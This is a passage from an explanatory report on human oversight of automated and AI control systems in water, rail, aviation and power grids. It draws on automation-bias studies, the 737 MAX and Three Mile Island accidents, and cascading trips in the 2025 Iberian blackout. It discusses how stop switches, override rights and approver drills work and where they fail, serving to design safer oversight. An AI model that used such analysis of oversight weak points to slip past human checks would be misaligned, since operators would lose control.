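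Approvers can also be tempted to accept advice instead of checking it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students an automated aid for a simulated flight task and had others rely on their instruments alone. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave bad advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

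These volunteers were not trained operators, and nobody would have died if they got it wrong, so a utility should not use 33% or 59% as estimates for its own staff. But the laboratory task was also easier in one way, because the automation failed often. If the AI at the pumping station proposes one schedule an hour and one in 1,000 is dangerous, the approver will see a dangerous one about every six weeks, after correctly accepting nearly a thousand safe ones.

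People also take longer to take over from automation than designers tend to hope. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The quickest took about two seconds and the slowest about 26 seconds. Drivers react faster when they can see a hazard coming, and Zhang and colleagues' 2019 review of 129 studies found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds. But a time budget shouldn't be based on the average, because some people take longer. If a train has five seconds to spare, its designers need to know how many supervisors would take more than five seconds to respond.

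False alarms also make people less likely to respond. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and found that about nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms. In the earlier pumping station example, 3.6% of the trigger's alarms were real. If operators treated those alarms the same way, they would respond to about one in 28 and ignore nearly every real danger. This extrapolates well beyond what the experiment tested, and an operator who can check a pressure gauge in two seconds may go on checking. Still, it is a good reason not to count "the operator will see the alarm" as a layer of protection when the alarm is nearly always false.

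### Pilots who should go around and land anyway

The best field data on whether people stop when a rule requires it come from airline pilots. An approach is "unstable" if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high at a set point before landing. Airline policy then generally requires a go-around, in which the pilots break off the landing, climb and try again.

Flight crews rarely abort a landing when their approach is unstable. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and only about 3% of those end in a go-around.

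The final report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), uses worldwide surveys of pilots and managers to explain why. Pilots underestimated the risk of landing and thought the criteria were unrealistic, and managers seldom followed up when crews broke the rule. Pilots also had a reason to hesitate, since they reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits.

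The 3% figure shows that people who have the authority, the training and a written instruction to stop will often carry on if carrying on has worked before. It does not mean that 97% of crews ignore imminent disaster, since most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing. Blajev and Curtis concede that the Foundation's own guidance may have encouraged go-arounds from approaches that carried very little risk.

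Nine years later, the problem is no better. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026) warned of an increase in unstable approaches that crews continued to a landing. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports the regulator's estimate that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event, such as a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. The notice also points out that crews learn the wrong lesson from experience, because each uneventful landing looks like evidence that the margin was big enough.

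A utility's supervisor is in much the same position if the AI goes slightly outside its limits twice a week without harm. She also has to explain the cost of a stop to her manager, but she doesn't have to explain letting the AI keep running if nothing goes wrong.

People without any such pressure may not press the button either. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a Massachusetts subway station, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, although the hazard was visible and pressing the button required no expertise or permission. He died ten days later.

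### Misread signals at La Porte and Three Mile Island

Operators who are alert and willing to act can still do the wrong thing if they misunderstand what is happening in the plant. In November 2014, liquid methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, got into the waste-gas vent pipes at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. The pressure alarms that followed were genuine, but staff attributed them to a familiar problem with liquid collecting in the pipes. Workers went to drain the liquid, as they had done many times before, and the release killed four of them.

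The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into Fatal 2014 Incident at DuPont La Porte* (2019) describes a long chain of failures, so misreading the pressure was only one cause. Investigators quoted by the Texas Tribune (2015) found no methyl mercaptan detectors on the floor where a worker opened the valve. The pressure alarms alerted staff to a problem, but a gas detector on that floor could have identified it.

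At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators overruled a safety system that was working correctly. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the top of the reactor's cooling system opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A lamp in the control room went out because the valve had received the signal to close, and operators mistakenly took this to mean that it had closed.

As cooling water escaped, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons a minute. Operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, and the reading on the one water-level gauge they relied on was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water towards it. Within minutes they shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Nobody blocked the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

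President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded in 1979 that it would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also criticised the conditions they worked in. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling in a similar event 18 months earlier, but nobody passed the lesson on.

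The operators had two hours, which was plenty of time to act, but they failed to understand the situation, so an extra hour might not have helped them.

US regulators responded by restricting when operators could override the pumps. Plants had to keep injecting water until certain conditions held, such as the water temperature being safely below boiling for the pressure in the system. The same approach would work at the pumping station. The operator could restart the motor after a high-pressure trip only if a second gauge, on a separate connection, showed normal pressure. She could still correct a false trip, but not just because she believed the first gauge was wrong.

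### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, by contrast, the pilots were right to fight the automatic system. This software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manuals because it expected pilots to treat any MCAS malfunction as a familiar fault and switch off the electric motor that trims the tail.

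Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor kept triggering MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down. The pilots brought the nose back up more than 20 times with switches on the control column, but each time they stopped, the software waited five seconds and pushed it down again. They never used the cutout switches, which would have stopped the software from doing so.

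Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that the company had tested this in a simulator without the other warnings a bad sensor would set off. On the real flight, the captain's control column was shaking to warn of a stall while other alerts indicated unreliable speed and altitude readings. A later congressional investigation found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

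By March 2019 pilots knew about the cutout switches, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them. But the switches also disconnected the electric trim the crew needed to undo what MCAS had already done. The alternative was a hand wheel, but at that speed the force of the air made it too hard to turn. The crew apparently switched the power back on, MCAS activated again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

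A cutout therefore has to leave the operator with the means to recover. At the treatment works, the switch that disconnects the AI must not also cut power to the inlet valve.

### Where intervention worked

The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely. They tried the cutout switches, saw that the problem stopped, and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. A third pilot in the cockpit could think about the problem while the other two flew.

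The failure came at the restart, when the airline put the aircraft back into service the next morning. The crew's maintenance report had left out the stall warning and their use of the cutout. Whoever approves a restart can only judge what other people have written down, so the brake at a utility should record each intervention automatically.

Slow processes give operators a better chance to override a bad command. In February 2021 an operator at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He changed it back at once. Local officials blamed a hacker, but the FBI could not confirm an intrusion, and a former city manager later blamed an employee's mistake. Whatever the cause, the operator had time to act, because the county sheriff said the water would have taken at least 24 hours to reach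 customers.

A quick look can be enough for an operator to correct a false activation if the fix is simple. The Tesla drivers described earlier could see that the road was clear, and pressing the accelerator ended the unwanted braking. A grid operator who suspects a false trip seldom has such a direct view of the conditions.

Accident records underrepresent successful interventions by operators, because a good intervention often leaves nothing to investigate. The records therefore cannot be used to estimate how often interventions succeed. In the successful interventions that were recorded, operators had a clear signal and could take a simple action that left the equipment usable.

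### Green's critique of oversight policies, and the replies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the people assigned to oversee it.

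Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

Much of Green's evidence concerns decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. An official who disagrees with the algorithm in such a case may never learn who was right. A water operator can compare the AI's command with a tank gauge and see the result within the hour, so her judgement can improve with practice. Green's first claim therefore applies less fully to infrastructure, but his second applies very well. If a utility writes "operator may intervene" next to a hazard that develops in a tenth of a second, the instruction gives it someone to blame but no protection, because no operator can react that quickly.

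One reply to Green is to identify the conditions that make oversight effective and then meet them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) lists four: the overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and the right intentions. The operators at Three Mile Island had the power to intervene but lacked the relevant facts. The crew of Flight 302 knew roughly what was wrong but lost the power to correct it. Pilots who continue an unstable approach usually have both the power and the facts.

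**Role-specific duties.** The UK regulator wants airlines to divide the work between the two pilots. One monitors the approach and calls out when it is unstable, and the other's set response is to go around. The captain may still land, but only if a specific hazard would make going around riskier. A control room could do the same by having one person compare the AI's behaviour with written limits and another operate the switch. This leaves much less to decide in the time available, but it costs a second salary, and two people can become complacent together.

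After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear industry introduced simulators that copied each plant's control room, and procedures that start from symptoms such as falling pressure, so operators no longer need to work out which accident they are having before acting. Training cannot shorten the response to a short circuit. Manual skills also fade if the AI does all the work, so operators need regular shifts in which either they or the old controller runs the plant.

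**Alarm limits.** EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guideline, suggests an average of no more than about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal operation. The water-plant detector discussed under false alarms would produce only 30 alarms a day at the pumping station, well within the guideline, but an operator would wait six months on average for a real one. Utilities should therefore set both a maximum number of alarms and a minimum share that must be real.

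Airport X-ray machines insert images of fictional weapons into scans of passengers' bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. A utility could similarly slip dangerous proposals into an approver's queue, while blocking them from reaching the pump. If the approvers caught 29 in a row, the utility could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten such proposals, provided the test cases resemble real ones. These drills would cheaply provide the sort of evidence Green asks for.

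For aircraft, Blajev and Curtis instead give priority to automatic warnings to the crew that an approach is unstable, which they think could be the most effective single improvement. Their view implies that people supervise better when a machine does some of the supervising.

### Trials with operators in control rooms

Several recent projects have tried out automation with working controllers, or AI with the people who train them. The evidence so far is limited, and little of it concerns emergencies.

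The most informative trial is on Dutch railways. Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, describe a simulation with seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers, who set routes, and six network controllers, who reschedule trains. They worked first with ordinary trains and then with trains that accelerate and brake by themselves under a driver's supervision. (This is conventional automation, not a learned AI controller.)

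When trains ran late, average workload rose from 2.8 to 3.4 on a seven-point scale with the automatic trains. It rose from 2.8 to 3.6 for traffic controllers and from 2.2 to 3.3 for network controllers. In a second scenario, with a police incident and a broken switch, the difference in workload was not statistically significant. Trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 over the day. The traffic and network controllers judged the system unacceptable for operational use in its current form.

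The participants saw identical scenarios both times and agreed that this made the second round easier. Practice should have lowered their workload, which makes the increase in workload more convincing. But the groups were small, technical faults interrupted some runs, and the researchers could neither simulate an emergency nor measure how well anyone performed. The trial shows that automation can add work to a control room during ordinary delays, but it does not show whether controllers would catch a dangerous command.

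Much of the extra work came from planning software that did not detect or resolve conflicts between trains, and from procedures that no longer matched how the work was divided. Both problems can be fixed. Some drivers also wanted the display to show when the automation planned to start braking, because they would be held responsible for its errors. Without that information, a driver has to choose between intervening too early and waiting until it is too late.

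*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a British trial in which two software agents took simulator exams from the course for trainee controllers. One agent followed rules drawn from expert interviews, and the other searched for efficient flight paths. In January 2025, instructors graded both unsatisfactory for safety. By August, a revised version of the rule-based agent had passed in planning, coordination and control, but it still failed on safety.

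Neither agent let aircraft get too close. They failed because they did not always give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller said nothing more, as trainees learn to do. The trial tested only the AI, but this standard also matters a great deal to a human supervisor. If the AI leaves two aircraft on paths that will cross unless it gives another instruction within 40 seconds, a person who takes over has 40 seconds to act. If the AI has already put the aircraft at different heights, that person has time to work out what is going on. An AI can be required to leave time for a human, just as a Simplex monitor leaves room for the backup controller.

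*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes another difficulty, using air traffic control as an example. When an AI predicts where aircraft will go, controllers no longer have to make those predictions themselves. The same AI may solve one conflict and create another, and a controller who has stopped predicting is less likely to spot the new one.

The Dutch-German grid operator TenneT has a tool called GridOptions, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues) describes as the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It gives operators several options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to make them think before they act. It is a sensible response to the students who followed bad advice, but it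 takes longer, and the paper gives no measurements of whether operators catch more errors with it.

Better data may come from AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project developing AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic. By September 2025, it had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and methods for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. That progress report includes no results from operators. The project plans two rounds of validation and runs until March 2027.

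### A public right to override

The overrides described so far belong to the operator's staff or to people in the cockpit. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes extending the power to city officials and community representatives for systems that manage electricity demand, public buildings and traffic signals. The proposal has three levels.

| Who can act | For how long | On what grounds |
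|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Up to 4 hours | Immediate risk to safety or to the system |
| Designated city official | Up to 72 hours | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service has crossed an agreed threshold |
| Civic board with community members | Up to 30 days | Serious, persistent or systemic harm |

Any resident could request an override but not impose one. An override would replace the AI's policy with a fallback that engineers had already tested, such as traffic signals on a fixed timetable with a pedestrian phase in every cycle, rather than simply switch the system off.

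One of the measures is a disparity ratio, which compares the harm to one group with the harm to everyone else:

*D* = (harm to the group ÷ its normal use) / (harm to others ÷ their normal use)

In a power shortage, harm is the electricity people go without. A ratio of 1 means both groups lose the same share of their supply. Mushkani suggests a default threshold of 1.2, with the actual value to be decided locally.

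Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations with invented data:

- **Power cuts.** Customers with medical or accessibility needs lost 49.7 megawatt-hours under the original controller and 14.2 with the override. Other customers' losses rose from 26.8 to 62.3, and the total stayed the same. The disparity ratio fell from 5.61 to 0.69.
- **Heating.** A community centre stayed warm for older visitors during two evening hours when the original schedule would have let it cool. This took 77 kilowatt-hours, about 1% more energy.
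- **Traffic signals.** The median wait for pedestrians fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose from 48 to 54 seconds.

These results are better evidence about the fallbacks than about the right to invoke them. The original power controller gave vulnerable customers low priority, and the fallback had a rule to protect them, so the improvement was close to inevitable. The simulated override also took effect when a measure crossed its threshold, with no allowance for people overlooking the reading, arguing about it or waiting for a meeting. City staff and community groups rehearsed the escalation steps in tabletop exercises, but they did not endorse particular thresholds, and there has been no field trial.

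If the fallback is better for the people who matter most, a city could run it all the time or write the fairness limit into the AI's controls, instead of relying on an override. The case for an override is that residents may notice harms the designers did not think to measure. But except for the engineer's emergency stop, the proposal requires officials to cite a measure that has crossed its threshold, so a harm that nobody measures would be hard to act on.

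The time limits suit slow harms. A civic board can deal with months of long waits at a crossing outside a care home, and an official has time to act on a pattern of unfair power cuts, but neither could respond in time to a burst main. Mushkani also acknowledges a risk that people will use overrides strategically. A pause that shortens the wait on one street may lengthen it on another, whose residents can file their own request.

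## Many brakes acting at once: blackouts and stalled vehicle fleets

A water company can treat a false trip at one pumping station as a local nuisance, but if it has a hundred stations and the brakes at all of them trip in the same minute, a whole region may lose its water even though every brake worked as its designer intended. This differs from the common-cause failures described under redundancy, in which one fault stops several parts of a brake from working.

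The best evidence comes from conventional equipment. Of the events below, only the stoppage of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco involved AI controllers. In the others, relays, train electronics and backup power supplies followed fixed rules.

### How correct trips add up to a failure

Suppose each of the hundred stations has the trigger from the false-alarm example, with 53 false trips a year, and each trip stops a pump for an hour. If the trips come at unrelated times, an average of 0.6 pumps out of the hundred are stopped at any moment, and the tanks easily make up for the lost pumping. But if every station uses the same detector of unfamiliar inputs with the same threshold, one record heatwave could trip all hundred at once. Each station may have the same number of false trips per year in both cases, so records from a single station can't show whether the company's stations are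 likely to trip together.

Shared software has the same effect. If the company installs an update at every station on the same night, and the update mishandles the change to summer time, all the stations will fail in the same hour.

Trips can also spread from one site to the next. For example, five pumps might feed one network, each delivering 100 litres a second, with overload protection that trips at 120. If one pump stops, the other four have to deliver 125 each, so they trip too. Raising the limit to 130 would let the network survive the loss of one pump but not two. In general, *n* equal pumps can survive the loss of one only if each normally runs at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its limit, which is 80% for five pumps.

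Restarting takes much longer when someone has to visit every site. With five technicians and two hours per visit, including the drive, restarting a hundred stations takes 40 hours. If each station's tank holds about eight hours of water, 80 tanks will run dry before their stations restart.

The earlier rule for setting a threshold, which weighs the harm from a missed trip (*M*) against the harm from a false one (*F*), therefore needs another term, because it assumes that a correct trip costs nothing. If a trip pushes neighbouring sites towards their own limits, it does some harm *S* whether or not the danger was real. With *p* again the probability of real danger, a trip is now worthwhile only when

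*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F* + *S*.

*S* is very small on a quiet day but very large when neighbouring sites are already near their limits. A brake that measures only its own site can't detect the difference. The brake's owner may also not care much about *S*, because other people bear most of it.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first there caused by overvoltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's finding that many factors interacted to raise the voltage quickly and generators disconnected in a cascade.

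In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing useful work. It is measured in megavars (MVAr). Equipment can raise the voltage nearby by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing reactive power. Long high-voltage lines supply reactive power when they carry little load, so voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing.

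Most large generators can adjust how much reactive power they absorb as the voltage changes. Spanish rules instead required wind and solar plants to absorb it in a fixed proportion to their output. When one of these plants reduced its output, it absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the Iberian grid twice began to swing back and forth. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines within Spain, but both measures reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. During the swings, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was too low. By 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand.

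Then the output of large renewable plants fell by about 500 MW in 48 seconds. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this drop alone removed about 100 MVAr of reactive power absorption. The table shows what followed. It is based on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing slides, and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which summarises the panel's earlier factual report.

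| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units cut output or disconnect, and rooftop solar may trip | 208 MW, plus up to 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer serving several plants near Granada trips | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts | |
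| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | |

The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, so their trip removed more absorption than the earlier 500 MW decline did. That raised the voltage at other plants, whose protection then disconnected them, which raised it further. Nineteen seconds passed between the Granada and Badajoz trips, and the last link to France opened eight seconds later.

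#### Which protections acted too early

When the Granada transformer tripped, the grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, below the 420 kV ceiling used in most of Europe and well below the 435 kV that Spain allowed. The relay was measuring the voltage on the other side of the transformer, in the 220 kV network that collects power from the plants. The voltage there may indeed have been too high. The last control-room readings of the grid before the Badajoz trips were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, also within Spain's limit, according to *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025).

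The panel found that some plants had thresholds below the level the rules required. Others tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass (Power Magazine, *Anatomy of a Blackout*). EPRI (2025) gave the typical setting for wind, solar and battery plants on Spain's 400 kV grid as about 1.11 times the nominal voltage, or 444 kV, for about a second. A relay with that setting, measuring on the grid side, would not have tripped at either Granada or Badajoz.

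Even correct relay settings might not have been enough. Spain let its grid run at up to 435 kV in some conditions, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest permitted operating voltage and the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect.

Nobody knows exactly how many of the trips were premature. Several plant owners told the panel they had no fault records, and pv magazine reports that gaps in the data left the cause of some disconnections unknown.

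The parties differ over which failure mattered most. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, called for a review of protection settings to prevent "incorrect" disconnections. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, puts more weight on grid control. It describes frequent overvoltage trips before that day as symptoms of a systemic problem, and counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. Each emphasis suits the party that paid for the analysis. The panel found fault with both the plants and the grid's voltage control. That seems right to me given the sequence above, because early trips started a cascade that a grid with more fast voltage control could have absorbed.

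#### Why load shedding did not stop the collapse

Automatic load shedding disconnects customers in stages when the grid's frequency falls. Falling frequency normally means too little generation, so removing demand restores the balance. In Spain and Portugal, load shedding started between 12:33:19 and 12:33:22, and the panel found that it worked as designed.

But the load-shedding scheme responded to low frequency, not high voltage, so it stayed idle while more than 2.5 GW of generation tripped. By the time the frequency fell far enough to trigger it, the peninsula was already losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Disconnecting customers also tends to raise the voltage, because it leaves lines more lightly loaded. EPRI makes this point about load shedding in general, not about that day, but Albustami and Taha cite the panel's evidence that overvoltages were widespread before and during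 the load shedding.

According to Albustami and Taha, the panel concluded that operators could not control voltage manually fast enough in the final 38 seconds, and that only equipment that adjusts voltage automatically could have limited the rise. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that more spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Spain synchronised with the rest of the European grid either.

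Operators fully restored Portugal's grid shortly after midnight and Spain's at about 4 am. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local power stations failed, and some generators and local network companies lost the voice links they needed to coordinate.

### Great Britain on 9 August 2019

Load shedding did stabilise the British grid six years earlier. After lightning struck a power line north of London, an offshore wind farm, a gas plant and many small generators disconnected. UKERC's *What happened on August 9th* explains that the combined loss exceeded the reserve, so the frequency kept falling until load shedding cut off 1.1 million customers.

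The British scheme has nine stages, and each acts only if the frequency keeps falling. The first, at 48.8 Hz, is meant to disconnect 5% of demand. It was the only one needed, and the frequency was back near 50 Hz within ten minutes of the first losses, according to UKERC's *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?* Disconnecting demand helped in Britain because the problem was too little generation, whereas in Spain it probably added to the overvoltage.

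All customers had power again within 45 minutes, but rail delays lasted into Sunday, two days later. *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019*, by E3C, a government and industry committee on energy emergencies, attributes the wider disruption to automatic safety systems rather than to the power cut itself.

Trains of two related types had protection that shut down their power electronics when the frequency fell to 49.0 Hz. ORR, the rail regulator, found that this protection acted within a fifth of a second and locked out 29 trains. They stopped before the frequency fell far enough for the grid's own load shedding to begin. Drivers reset seven of them, but the other 22 had to wait for a technician with a laptop to clear the lock-out. Two more trains got stuck because of the stranded ones, and passengers had to leave 30 trains and walk to safety.

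Calling a technician is a reasonable precaution when a single train has an electronic fault. The designers had apparently not planned for 22 trains needing one at the same time, on lines that the stopped trains were blocking. The frequency recovered within minutes, but the trains stayed locked out for hours afterwards.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres protect their computers from voltage dips by switching to batteries and then to generators. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch almost simultaneously, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* warns that such losses can happen even when the grid's protection clears a fault normally.

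A shared rule explains much of it. Many data centres tolerate one or two voltage dips but switch to backup power and stay on it after a third within a short time. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. In Virginia, the faulty line automatically tried to reconnect several times, as power lines commonly do, and each attempt caused another dip that counted towards the data centres' limit.

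A sudden loss of demand is a problem because it leaves generators producing too much, which raises the frequency, and lines carrying less, which raises the voltage. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* notes that planners had prepared for large losses of generation, but not for losses of demand on this scale. Neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level that day, though operators had to bring the voltage down. Many sites needed someone to switch them back by hand, and their demand stayed off the grid for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*.

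It has happened at least twice more in the same area:

| Date | Demand lost |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2024 | About 1,500 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | About 1,500 MW |
| 22 July 2026 | About 3,800 MW |

The figures are from PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, and from *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation by its reliability engineering manager, Wharton (2026). NERC's chief engineer gave a higher figure of 1.8 GW for February 2025 in Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

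The July 2026 event was the largest PJM had experienced. Its operators brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC's standards allow. But the loss of demand was two and a half times that of 2024. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnected too early. Cryptocurrency mines also drop their demand during voltage dips, and NERC (2026) published a separate review of them in January.

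Some of these data centres run AI models, but conventional power equipment disconnected them. For their owners, each transfer was a success because the backup kept the computers running. Each transfer also disturbed the grid, and the term *S* in the formula above represents that harm. An owner who pays heavily for a lost server but nothing for disturbing the grid will choose a sensitive threshold.

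### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights on major roads. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. A little after 7 pm, Waymo told reporters that it had suspended service, according to Mission Local (2025). The cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon.

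Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that this is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that the outage caused a spike in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed replies, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

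An example with invented numbers, since Waymo did not publish its own, shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten remote staff each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day they receive five a minute and nobody waits. If a blackout raises that to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, requests from 600 cars are waiting, and a new one will take 30 minutes to reach the front. Twenty staff could keep up, but on a normal day they would be idle about seven-eighths of the time.

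The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often cross without help. They do not give a failure rate, because Waymo did not say how many requests the cars made or how many cars stalled.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. The outage therefore triggered the cars' requests for help and weakened the connection used to send them. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in August 2023, when about ten Cruise taxis stalled in the city and the company blamed a music festival for overloading the network.

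Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise accident appears earlier, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That distinction helps assign responsibility but is less useful for design, because stopping to request remote help was safe only if someone answered promptly. The size of the remote team was therefore effectively part of the brake. Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should demand proof that fleets can handle an earthquake. During an earthquake, stalled cars could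 block a street and delay a fire engine.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, it later began a fleet-wide software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts.

### Design responses and their costs

**Staggered thresholds** can keep many brakes from tripping at once. Suppose a hundred pumps share an overloaded power line whose voltage is sagging. If every pump trips after one second of low voltage, they all stop. If the company divides them into ten groups, with delays from one to ten seconds, the first few groups to trip may relieve the line enough for the rest to keep running. Britain's nine stages of load shedding work on this principle. The drawbacks are that the last group runs at low voltage for ten times as long, which overheats motors, and that the first group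 trips most often unless the company rotates the order.

Staggering the trip delays works only if each trip eases the strain on the units still connected. In the Spanish blackout, each trip made the next more likely, so staggered delays would have slowed the cascade without stopping it. Slowing it might still have helped if fast voltage control had been available to act in the extra seconds.

Restarts need staggering too. If a hundred stations, or sixty data centres, reconnect in the same second, the surge can trip them again. The Iberian panel wants clear rules for reconnecting small solar units after a blackout, because power flowing in too early can bring down a partly restored grid.

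**Ride-through rules** require equipment to stay connected through a disturbance of a given size and length. The panel recommends them for small solar units when voltage is high, and recommends checking that larger plants' settings match what the grid needs. It also wants Spain to keep its grid below 420 kV. Generators that must tolerate 435 or 440 kV would then have a margin of 15 to 20 kV instead of 5 kV or less.

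This requires owners to buy sturdier equipment and accept some extra wear, and grid operators to buy more reactors to hold the voltage down. Small units are the hardest to fix because there are so many and grid operators can't see most of them. A ride-through rule also adds a risk when it applies to a brake on an AI controller. A learned controller is most likely to get unfamiliar readings and make a mistake during a disturbance, so a brake that waits ten seconds for things to settle lets a bad command act for ten seconds. The rule should therefore cover precautionary trips and leave the pressure switch free to cut the motor at once.

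Operators can also look for cascades before they happen. Albustami and Taha's method takes a possible first trip, predicts the voltage at every other relay, and finds which would trip next. In simulations, including a grid of 2,000 nodes that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the relays' reaction time. But the method needs each plant's actual relay settings, and the panel had trouble getting such data even after a blackout.

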